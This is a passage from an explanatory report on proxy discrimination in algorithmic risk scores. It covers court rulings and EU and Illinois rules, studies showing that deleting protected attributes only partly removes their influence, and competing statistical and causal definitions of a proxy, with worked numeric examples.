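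State courts therefore have to find limits elsewhere. The best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when refusing probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because COMPAS took his sex into account.

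The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The formula was a trade secret, so the court could not determine who was right. It held that using sex was acceptable either way if it made the score more accurate, because accuracy served both the courts and defendants. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

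Loomis did not argue that the score violated his constitutional right to equal protection, so the ruling leaves that question open. That argument might have been stronger. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had figures showing that police arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women the same age. The Court accepted the figures for the sake of argument but still found them too weak to justify treating all young men differently. A state defending a risk score could answer that sex is only one of many inputs, whereas the beer law depended on sex and age alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so it has not said which view is right, and the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts.

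### Insurance, credit and policing in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave accuracy much less weight in its *Test-Achats* judgment of 1 March 2011. A 2004 directive required insurers to stop using sex to calculate premiums and benefits, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. For example, women live longer on average, and young women have fewer serious car accidents than young men. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exception.

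The court struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012, without finding anything wrong with the statistics. It reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums for men and women, so an exception that could last forever worked against that aim. This reasoning is narrower than saying that insurers can never justify using sex, but in practice the ruling banned its use for new contracts.

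Insurers could still use inputs that correlate with sex. In guidelines issued after the judgment, the European Commission said that an insurer could charge more to insure a car with a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. This test for proxies doesn't depend on intent, but it is harder to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs, because somebody has to show that each one predicts claims for a reason other than its link with sex.

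Regulation B lets an American lender consider any information it obtains unless it uses the information to discriminate. Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive instead requires a European lender to base its credit check on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. The directive also bans the use of the "special categories" of data in EU privacy law, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, and it does not let lenders use social networks as an outside source. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

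Sex and age are not special categories, so this list does not cover them, though other equality laws may. The requirement that information be financial and relevant probably excludes more inputs than the list does. For example, even if a lender found that people who fill in forms at night default more often, it would have trouble describing the time of day as a financial circumstance.

The EU's AI Act goes further by banning a kind of prediction. Since 2 February 2025, nobody in the EU may use an AI system to predict, solely from profiling or from someone's personality traits and characteristics, whether that person will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not apply to systems that support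 a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

The Act bans police predictions of offending based "solely" on profiling. An Eastside address could not be the whole basis for a prediction, but the Act does not say how much other evidence is enough. Police tools that assess the risk of offending using more than profiling are legal, although the Act classes them as high-risk and sets extra requirements for them. A table of points that officials add up on paper may not count as an AI system.

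The AI Act also addresses how to correct a bias without looking at the protected attribute, a problem Regulation B leaves unsolved. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

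So a European developer may have a legal way to neutralise ethnic origin that an American lender lacks for race. The permission covers only finding and removing bias in the system, and does not let a bank collect applicants' ethnic origin for use in their scores.

### Illinois and the ZIP code

Legislators sometimes ban a proxy by name. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. It also forbids them to "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". ZIP codes are postal districts, and many American cities are so segregated that a ZIP code reveals a good deal about a person's likely race.

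Illinois therefore combines the two approaches, banning both the use of ZIP codes and discriminatory effects. If an employer removes ZIP codes and the model picks up the same pattern from applicants' schools or commute lengths, the ZIP code ban no longer helps, but the effects ban still might. Unlike the new Regulation B, the effects ban doesn't require proof that anyone intended the result.

The ZIP code clause can be read in two ways. It could forbid an employer's AI to use ZIP codes at all, because they are such an obvious proxy. Or it could forbid using them only as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, which would leave an employer free to use them for other purposes, such as checking whether a delivery driver lives near the depot. The second reading fits the words better, but it again raises the question of what makes an input a proxy, which the Act does not define.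 Regulation B's rule on telephone listings avoids this difficulty because it bars lenders from considering a listing in the applicant's name for any reason.

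## Does deleting an input stop a model from using it?

Deleting an input stops a model from using it directly, but the remaining inputs may still reveal much of the same information.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Ten percent of group A defaulted and 30 percent of group B did. Ninety percent of group B live in the east of the city, compared with 10 percent of group A. Within each group, people in the east and the west default equally often, so once the bank knows a borrower's group, the address does not help predict default. The bank then deletes the group column and fits a model that predicts default from the address alone.

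| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers from group A | 50 | 450 |
| Borrowers from group B | 450 | 50 |
| Defaults | 5 + 135 = 140 | 45 + 15 = 60 |
| Score | 28% | 12% |

Most of group B now gets the higher score, so the group's average is 26.4 percent, while group A's is 13.6 percent. Removing the group column has narrowed the gap between the averages from 20 percentage points to 12.8.

Deleting the input also creates new errors. The 50 members of group A who live in the east get a score of 28 percent, although only 10 percent of people like them default. A simple calibration check would not catch this, because 28 percent of all people with that score do default.

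The weight of a deleted input passes to the inputs correlated with it. In a model that adds up weights, with one yes-or-no input left, the new weight is

new weight = own weight + deleted weight × d

Here d is group B's share among people who have the remaining input minus its share among people who don't. Group B makes up 90 percent of the east and 10 percent of the west, so d is 0.8 and the address gets 0 + 20 × 0.8 = 16 points, which is the difference between 28 and 12. In the invented bail score, an Eastside address went from one point to two by the same formula, since 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

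Several weak clues can together reveal a person's group better than one strong clue. Suppose the bank also records what kind of phone people have, and phones follow the same 90 and 10 percent pattern but are otherwise unrelated to address or default. A model with both inputs keeps 15.6 points of the 20-point gap. When the remaining inputs predict default only by revealing the group, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in group membership that those inputs explain. That share is 64 percent for the address alone and 78 percent for the address and phone together.

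Deleting a forbidden input would stop a model from using it if that input were unrelated to all the others and to every combination of them. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is never the case in large real datasets.

### A simulated mortgage lender

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested the effect of deleting inputs on a simulated mortgage lender. The applicants were about 3,000 real people who had applied for mortgages in the Boston area in 1990. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected unusually detailed information about their debts, credit histories, jobs and properties. The data recorded whether a lender approved each application, but not whether the borrower later defaulted. Gillis therefore fitted a model of approvals without race as an input and used it to simulate defaults, scaled to match a published default rate.

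The lender's own model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It learned from 2,000 applicants, with about 40 inputs each, and then scored 2,000 others. The lender charged more for riskier loans, so a gap in predicted risk led to a gap in price.

Gillis first checked how well the other inputs predicted protected attributes, using AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a random person with some characteristic above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for whether the applicant was married.

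She compared how well the loan data and the census version of ZIP codes identified Black applicants, and concluded that the loan data did better. Her reported AUCs, 0.79 for the loan data and 0.86 for ZIP codes, contradict this, but her graph matches her discussion, so she probably swapped the two numbers. If so, a ban on ZIP codes, like the one in Illinois, could leave a lender with inputs that reveal race even better than ZIP codes do.

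When the model could not use race, it still predicted higher risks for minority applicants than for white ones. When Gillis also removed the ten inputs most correlated with race, the gap between the groups' median risks narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone more similar scores. She shows these gaps in graphs and does not state their size.

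*Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes an earlier version of the simulation, which also included a model that used race. Deleting race from that model changed the gap very little. This is expected, because the simulation assumed that race had no effect of its own on default. An accurate model would have given race almost no weight, so deleting it would have shifted almost no weight to other inputs. The gap came from differences between the groups in those other inputs, such as debt or credit history.

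The simulation therefore shows that deleting race may not equalise prices, but it doesn't show that the model reconstructed race. Some reconstruction may have happened earlier. If Boston lenders in 1990 turned people down because of their race, a model of approvals that left out race would have shifted part of its weight to correlated inputs, and those weights would have affected the simulated defaults. Gillis and Spiess also cite a study of real mortgages by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, which found that excluding race had a limited effect too.

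Better data could make this problem smaller or larger. Gillis notes that race may help predict default only because it stands in for something the lender can't see, such as wealth. If the lender gets good data on wealth, race is no longer useful. But if age affects a borrower's future income directly, it stays useful, and more data allow a model to infer it more accurately, until deleting the age column makes no difference.

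### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people and show ads to other users who resembled them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company over discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement in March 2019, Facebook made a separate version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences. This version could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code, or the profile field "interested in".

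Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. They used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people whose sex and age they knew, and gave each list to both versions. They then showed the same advertisement for Google's search engine to the resulting audiences, and Facebook reported who saw it.

With a list of women, 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad through the original tool were women, compared with 91.2 percent through the new tool. With a list of men, the share of men fell only from over 99 percent to over 95 percent. The results for age were similar. With a list of people aged 18 to 24, the average age of viewers was about 22 with either tool.

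Facebook did not report viewers' race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues measured it indirectly. They made lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina and had each tool build an audience from them. They then estimated what share of two much larger voter lists those audiences contained.

| Original list | Tool | Share of larger Black list | Share of larger white list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
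| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this table the racial gap is slightly larger with the new tool, although it was slightly smaller when the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race. Race was not among the fields that Facebook agreed to drop, so the result is more relevant to dropping possible proxies for race, such as ZIP code and school, than to dropping race itself. The result is also only suggestive, because most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists and their race is unknown.

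The single-sex lists were an extreme test. The tool looks for whatever distinguishes the people on a list from other users, so being on the list is in effect its label. If everyone on the list is a woman, that label is nearly the same as sex, and deleting sex from the inputs doesn't change the label.

A more realistic test used a list of Facebook's own employees, as an employer might to find similar recruits. Men made up 88 percent of the people who saw the resulting job ad, compared with 54 percent when the list was random. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent, compared with 15 percent for the random list.

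Even a balanced audience did not guarantee balanced results, because Facebook uses another algorithm to choose who in an audience sees an ad. When Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised different jobs to the same audience, men made up 66 percent of those who saw the ad for artificial intelligence jobs, while women made up 72 percent of those who saw the ad for supermarket jobs. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the earlier settlement. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed in a settlement with the US Justice Department to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads.

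### Race in medical images

An X-ray has no race field to delete, and radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race and tried to find out how the models did it.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
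|---|---|
| X-rays | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The obvious explanations accounted for little of the models' success. Differences in bone density did not explain it, since the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95 after the researchers removed that information from chest X-rays. The models also did not depend on any one part of the image that could be cropped out. They usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole, and they did better than guessing even when images were reduced to four pixels by four. Gichoya and colleagues could not say what the models were detecting.

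An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.66 from 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the study's training method may have weakened the result, but they could not check this without access to the data.

These models were trained to predict race. A model trained to find disease might ignore the same information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) tested this more directly with models that detect conditions such as an enlarged heart. The researchers left the part of each model that summarises an image unchanged and trained only a new final step to predict race, age or sex from the summary. The summaries contained a lot of information about all three, and the study links this to unequal performance between groups.

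That makes it more likely that disease models use race, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the original final step might give the information no weight. Some evidence also suggests that developers can reduce this information. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that training on altered copies of images made race harder for AI to detect and made the models fairer.

### When many models are equally accurate

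Because of findings like these, exclusion has a poor reputation among researchers, who often call it fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) agrees that exclusion can't guarantee fairness but argues that it often helps and has little downside. Model multiplicity means that several models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still make different decisions about many people.

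This can happen when many people are close to the threshold. Suppose a model predicts whether people earn at least $50,000, and 100 people each have a 52 percent chance of doing so. Predicting "yes" for all of them would be right about 52 times, and predicting "no" about 48 times. Switching all 100 predictions from "yes" to "no" therefore loses only about four correct answers, but if most of the 100 are women, far fewer women get a "yes".

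Including a protected attribute can move many such people across the threshold, especially in logistic regression, which adds up weights and converts the total to a probability along an S-shaped curve. Belonging to a group changes the total by the same amount for everyone, but it changes the probability most in the middle, where the curve is steepest. An increase that raises one person's probability from 90 to 95 percent would raise another's from 50 to 68 percent.

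Höltgen and Oliver demonstrated this with New York census data, using only education and sex to predict income. The model predicted a high income for 47.7 percent of men and 21.2 percent of women, and 70.0 percent of its predictions were correct. Without sex as an input, it predicted a high income for 38.9 percent of men and 44.9 percent of women, and 69.9 percent of its predictions were correct. Women now received high-income predictions more often than men because more of them had advanced degrees, although the model slightly overestimated their chances near the threshold.

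They then ran larger tests on two sets of US census data and on records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees, in which each tree is trained to correct the errors of earlier ones. Deleting a protected attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1 percent. It reduced the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions by 15 to 80 percent, but by only about 20 percent for race.

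Höltgen and Oliver take their practical example from Austria, where the employment service designed an algorithm to decide which job seekers should get expensive training. People with the worst prospects would not qualify, and the formula lowered an applicant's estimated prospects if she was a woman. Defenders said the formula reflected real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built similar models with the Swiss records.

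| Model | Men refused training | Women refused training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |

These results are a good reason not to assume that a model needs a protected attribute to be accurate. They don't contradict the evidence that deleting an input only partly removes its influence. In the bank example, too, deletion removed only 7.2 of the 20 points.

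The argument about thresholds also applies better to yes-or-no decisions than to prices. A lender that sets interest rates from the whole range of scores would charge someone with a 52 percent risk of default much more than someone with a 30 percent risk, so it cares about errors that a count of correct yes-or-no answers would miss. Some people may also be worse off even when overall accuracy is similar. Höltgen and Oliver accept that the benefits of using a protected attribute may outweigh the harms in some medical settings, and they recommend testing models both with and without it. They did not compare deletion with methods designed to remove an input's influence, and those methods might reduce the gap further.

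### Can deletion hide a bias?

Tan and colleagues argue that deletion can make a biased model harder to detect and correct. If the bias is in the labels, deleting race from the inputs doesn't remove it. When race is included, much of the bias may appear in the weight on race, where people can see it. Without race, the bias spreads across all the correlated inputs. They think the main benefit of deletion is that it lets an organisation incorrectly claim that its model is unbiased.

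Suppose the bank recorded late payments as defaults more readily for group B, and this explains the whole difference between the groups. A model with both columns would give group membership 20 points and the address none, so an inspector would know to check how the bank treated the two groups. If the group column were deleted, the inspector would instead see 16 points for living in the east, which looks like an effect of the neighbourhood.

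Putting the group column back afterwards might not show whether group membership had affected the scores. If the inspector fitted a new model to the bank's scores using both group and address, address would predict every score perfectly, so group membership would get a weight of zero. The inspector might then wrongly conclude that it had made no difference.

Tan and colleagues argue this but do not measure how often deletion misleads inspectors. Their argument also applies mainly to people who look for bias in a model's weights. Anyone who knows which group each borrower belongs to can see the gap by comparing the average scores, 13.6 and 26.4 percent. Gillis could compare white and minority applicants this way because US law requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race.

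## What counts as indirect use, and how is it detected?

Two groups' average scores may differ because one group has larger debts, so a gap does not by itself show that a model uses group membership indirectly. To find indirect use, an inspector first needs a definition of a proxy. The loosest definition, any input correlated with the forbidden one, covers almost every input. Income, debt, education, occupation and past arrests all differ on average between racial groups in the United States, so a ban on every input correlated with race would leave lenders and courts with hardly anything to put in a score.

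When correlation is the test for a proxy, the result also depends on which population the inspector examines. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, imagines a hiring program sold around the world. One of its inputs is unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in the state of Georgia, and strongly related in Atlanta, where the program is most popular.

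Some inputs that are correlated with a forbidden attribute are not proxies for it. Suppose a hospital uses a genetic test to predict who will develop sickle cell anaemia. The gene variant is more common in some racial groups than others, so the test result is correlated with race. But the model uses the result because the variant causes the disease. One way to exclude such cases, which Tschantz takes from earlier work, is to call an input a proxy only if the forbidden attribute predicts the outcome better than the input does.

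### Association, causation and intention

Tschantz surveys the definitions that lawyers and computer scientists use and breaks them into parts. Some parts concern statistical association, some concern cause and effect, and some concern what people intend. They give different answers about a ZIP code in a loan model:

| Basis of the definition | The ZIP code is a problem if |
|---|---|
| Association | it predicts applicants' race |
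| Causation: influence | it predicts race, and changing it changes the score |
| Causation: reason for use | the model relies on it because it predicts race |
| Intention | someone chose it in order to disadvantage a racial group |

In a segregated city, ZIP code meets the association definition even if the model gives it a weight of zero. A definition that also requires the input to influence the model's predictions excludes inputs the model ignores, but it still covers ZIP code when it predicts default for a reason unrelated to the protected trait, such as the closure of a large local factory.

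The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call a ZIP code a proxy for race if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link with race. An inspector can look for this by putting race back into the data, refitting the model and seeing how much weight the ZIP code loses. In the invented bank example, an eastern address added 16 points to the predicted risk of default when the group column was missing and nothing when it was present, so the address was purely a stand-in for group membership. In the invented bail score, an Eastside address fell from two points to one, so half its weight came from standing in for group membership. Putting race back into the data would hardly change the weight on the sickle cell test.

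This comparison of weights can mislead if two inputs carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common fitting method that favours small weights, gives each of two identical inputs half the weight that either would get alone. The weights then don't show which input is a proxy for the other, so an inspector would need some knowledge of the subject to tell.

A definition based on intent, like the one in the CFPB's new commentary on Regulation B, is much narrower, though it can cover a lender that picks ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants but fails to do so. Most authors in the survey hold that intent makes proxy discrimination worse but is not required for it.

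Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. The more of the conditions an input meets, and the more strongly it meets them, the better the case for calling it a proxy. He doubts that researchers should try to define proxy discrimination exactly and then eliminate it, because any exact definition would be either artificially narrow or so broad that it prohibited almost all prediction. That seems right about the general term, but an inspector still has to pick a test, and which models fail depends on that choice.

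### Searching inside a model

Under the test in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), a model uses a proxy if some component of it both predicts the protected attribute (association) and affects the output (influence). A component can be a single input or an intermediate calculation in the model.

They illustrate the test with a bank that decides home loans by ZIP code. Suppose there are four ZIP codes of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely Black, and half the people in each are keen to borrow. The bank could use any of these rules:

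| Rule | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted | Does a component predict race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the two white ZIP codes | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Accept the two suburban ZIP codes, one white and one Black | 50% | 50% | No |
| Accept keen applicants from white ZIP codes and reluctant ones from Black ZIP codes | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The last rule lets the bank offer loans to both groups equally often and still lend mostly to white people, because reluctant applicants are less likely to take the loan. Comparing offer rates would not distinguish this rule from the harmless suburban one, but examining the steps of each rule would, because this one begins by sorting ZIP codes into white and Black.

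Real components seldom match a group perfectly, so Datta and colleagues measure how closely a component X matches a protected attribute Z:

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains about a person's group after learning the component's value, H(X|Z) is the reverse, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both. The result is 0 if the component and the group are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In the bank example from the last section, where the address matched the group for 90 percent of borrowers, the result is 0.36.

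The measure requires the component to predict the group and the group to predict the component. If the first were enough, the whole list of inputs would be a proxy and almost every model would fail, because a long enough list nearly always predicts race. The second requirement narrows the search to the part that carries the group information. For example, if only the last digit of a ZIP code reveals race, only a component that uses that digit counts as a proxy.

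Influence is the probability that the model's output changes when the component's value for one random person is replaced with its value for another. It is 50 percent in all three rules above.

The program searches by taking each piece of the model in turn, such as one question in a decision tree or a whole branch, and separating it from the rest. If the same piece appears several times, the program tries every combination of its appearances. It then calculates the piece's influence and its association with the protected attribute, and reports the piece if both exceed limits the inspector has set. Finally, a person decides whether each reported use is acceptable, since a lender may have a good reason for some.

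Datta and colleagues tried this on census records of about 48,000 people, with a decision tree that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had removed gender from the inputs. The search found that the tree's first question was about relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". In a tree built from 125 Japanese credit applications, the first question was whether the applicant had a job. The answer's association with gender was only 0.020, but that was four times the figure for the whole tree. A lender could argue that it needs to know whether applicants have jobs.

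The limits are hard to set. The researchers also tested the promotion rule behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven, Connecticut, promoted no firefighters because too few minority candidates had qualified. Some of the firefighters sued and won in the US Supreme Court. The rule's association with race was 0.044, and its separate branches for captains and lieutenants scored 0.051 and 0.060. A limit low enough to flag this rule would also flag a great many parts of ordinary models.

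The search has other weaknesses. It can miss many small proxies that matter only in combination, it needs access to the model's code, and the number of pieces becomes unmanageable for a large neural network. It also depends on how someone wrote the program. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable conditions:

- Using the protected attribute directly counts as use.
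- Replacing an input with a formula that reproduces it exactly changes nothing.
- Adding an input that the model ignores changes nothing.
- A model whose inputs carry no information about the attribute is not using it.

Datta and colleagues therefore apply the definition to the code, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different results. The bank could rewrite its disguised rule as a list of eight instructions, one for each combination of ZIP code and keenness. No piece of the list would sort people exactly by race, and the highest association between any piece and race would fall from 1 to about 0.2. Datta and colleagues accept that their method does not work against someone trying to evade it.

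### Four scores on one causal graph

Another family of definitions depends on how the inputs came to be related. A causal graph is a set of arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. Suppose a lender's graph has these arrows:

- from group to district, because landlords have turned group B away from the west
- from group to income, because employers discriminate
- from district to income, because the east has fewer jobs
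- from district and from income to the score, because the model uses both

Suppose also that living in the east lowers a person's income by $4,000 a year, and that belonging to group B lowers it by another $6,000. The model adds one risk point for every $1,000 that income is below $50,000, and two points for living in the east.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, offer two ways to judge such a graph. In their sceptical view, every route from group to score is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, one that group membership affects in a way people accept. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted a smaller share of women than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Someone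 who thinks applicants freely choose their department would treat that choice as a resolving variable.

On the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, which Kilbertus and colleagues define as something that group membership affects but that should not affect the score. In an imagined test, the lender moves everyone to the east and then everyone to the west, and the scores should have the same distribution both times.

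Kusner, Loftus and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They call a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Anything that group membership affects, such as the person's district or income, may also differ in this comparison. They demonstrated the idea by predicting law students' first-year grades. Race and sex affect students' earlier grades and entrance exam scores, so neither grades nor scores can be used directly as inputs. One solution, as *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) explains, is to assume that unobserved personal factors also affect grades and scores, estimate those factors and base the prediction on them alone.

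The table applies these definitions to the lender's score and three alternatives. Income is treated as a resolving variable in one column, and district as a proxy in the next. The average gap is calculated with 90 percent of group B and 10 percent of group A living in the east, as in the bank example.

| Score based on | Income resolves | District is a proxy | Counterfactual fairness | Average gap, B minus A |
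|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, plus 2 points for the east | Fails | Fails | Fails | 10.8 |
| Income only | Passes | Fails | Fails | 9.2 |
| Income, minus 4 points for the east | Fails | Passes | Fails | 6 |
| Income, minus 4 for the east and 6 for group B | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0 |

Deleting the district satisfies the sceptical view, because group membership can then affect the score only through income. It does not satisfy the benevolent view, because moving to the east would still lower a person's income by $4,000 and so add four points to their score. To cancel that effect, the lender has to keep the district in the model and subtract four points for people in the east. A counterfactually fair score even needs each borrower's group as an input. Among scores that add up points in this way, only one that gave everybody the same number would pass all three tests.

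Path-specific definitions let the lender bar some routes and allow others. Barring every route through the district gives the same results as the proxy column, while barring only the direct arrow from district to score gives the same results as the column where income resolves. This flexibility is useful, but somebody has to defend each choice.

The lender also has to know the size of each effect, which it can misjudge from its records. Comparing incomes in the two districts would give a difference of $8,800, because the east has fewer jobs as well as more members of group B (4,000 + 0.8 × 6,000). A credit based on that difference, 8.8 points, would be more than twice what the benevolent view requires. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that the lender cannot, in general, tell from records alone whether a score passes the sceptical test, since two different graphs can produce the same data.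 It has to argue for its graph on other grounds, and people who disagree about why group B earns less will disagree about the result.

### When causal fairness leads to a lottery

A definition can match people's intuitions and still have consequences that nobody wants. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a university choosing among 100,000 applicants. In their causal graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both an applicant's preparation and test score. The university knows only race and test score. It wants more of its students to graduate and its class to be more diverse.

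For each causal definition they studied, they calculated the best admissions policy that satisfied it. In each case, some other policy would have produced both more graduates and more diversity. They then proved that, under mild assumptions, this happens for almost every possible population under most of the definitions. The same is true of the remaining definition in common cases, including this simulation. "Almost every" means roughly that a population picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

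Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result. The only policies that satisfied it admitted every applicant with the same probability, whatever their race or test score. For example, say the applicant with the best chance of admission has an 80 percent chance. If this applicant had belonged to the other race, a different education might have led to any test score, so fairness requires the average chance across those possible scores to be 80 percent too. Since nobody's chance is above 80 percent, the average can only be that high if every applicant of the other race has an 80 percent chance. By the same argument in reverse, everyone of the first race must also have an 80 percent chance.

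If the university also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, the policy could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The argument depends on the imagined test score being unpredictable. If changing race always moved a score by the same number of points, the university could satisfy the definition with a different cut-off for each race. The lender's graph above has such fixed effects, which is why one of its scores could be counterfactually fair and still useful. Nilforoshan and colleagues think fixed effects are rare, since race affects different people's education in different ways. Some path-specific definitions avoid the lottery by comparing broader groups of applicants, but they usually still lead to fewer graduates and less diversity than the university could achieve.

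These results show that applying the definitions makes admissions worse, if admissions are judged by graduation and diversity. The results matter less to someone who thinks that using race, even indirectly, is wrong whatever it achieves, a view that fits Raz's account of reasons that people must not act on. The policies that do better also set a separate cut-off for each race, which is the kind of open racial classification that many bans are meant to prevent.

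### What would it mean to change someone's race?

The causal definitions have a more basic difficulty because nobody can assign people to a race the way a researcher can randomly assign patients to a drug. Many statisticians follow the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that anyone who talks about the effect of race must say exactly what would change.

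*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that the definition of counterfactual fairness means nothing until people choose which imagined worlds to compare. For example, if a borrower from group B had belonged to group A, she might have grown up on the same street with different parents, or in another district with a different school.

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by changing how others perceive a person's race, for example by putting different names on identical job applications. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly prefer to imagine changing a proxy, such as a name or a language, because it is clearer what that would involve. This approach works well for studying a manager who reads names, but it is less useful for a credit model that doesn't take names as an input, where the concern is how race has already affected a borrower's income and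 address.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that race is not separate from its proxies. In 1920, when the law reserved naturalisation for white people and people of African birth or descent, an Oregon court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the US military, could become a citizen. The government appealed, and a higher court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood, born at Amritsar" was white. The Supreme Court ruled that he was not. The judges used caste, ancestry and birthplace to decide his race. A method for removing the effect of race from data on birthplace assumes that the two are distinct.

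American courts have not settled on a definition either. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, they have called ancestry and location proxies for race, but have declined to say the same of pending criminal charges or hairstyles closely associated with Black people. The article argues that what counts as a racial proxy is a moral and political question, which programmers now answer by intuition. This is a strong objection to leaving the choice to programmers, but a weaker one to simple comparisons between groups, because a lender can check whether people who describe themselves as Black get worse scores without first deciding what race is.

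### The most revealing range of an input

Lenders need a test they can apply to hundreds of inputs, and many rely on informal lists that mark inputs green, yellow or red. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, November 2026) proposed a more consistent test. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending company that funded the research. Upstart has applied for patents on the methods, so it could profit if lenders adopt them.

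The test looks for the part of an input that reveals the most about group membership. For a numerical input such as length of credit history, the lender might sort people by its value and divide them into ten ranges of equal size. For a category such as occupation, it takes each value separately. It finds the share of people in each range who belong to the group and compares the highest share with a threshold:

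T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

Here p is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is how strong the evidence of membership must be. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of something by the strength of new evidence for it. If a group makes up 3 percent of applicants, the odds that a random applicant belongs to it are 3 to 97. Evidence with a strength of 19 raises those odds to 57 to 97, a probability of about 37 percent.

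| Group's share (p) | Threshold with B = 19 | Strength of evidence needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 3% | 37% | 614 |

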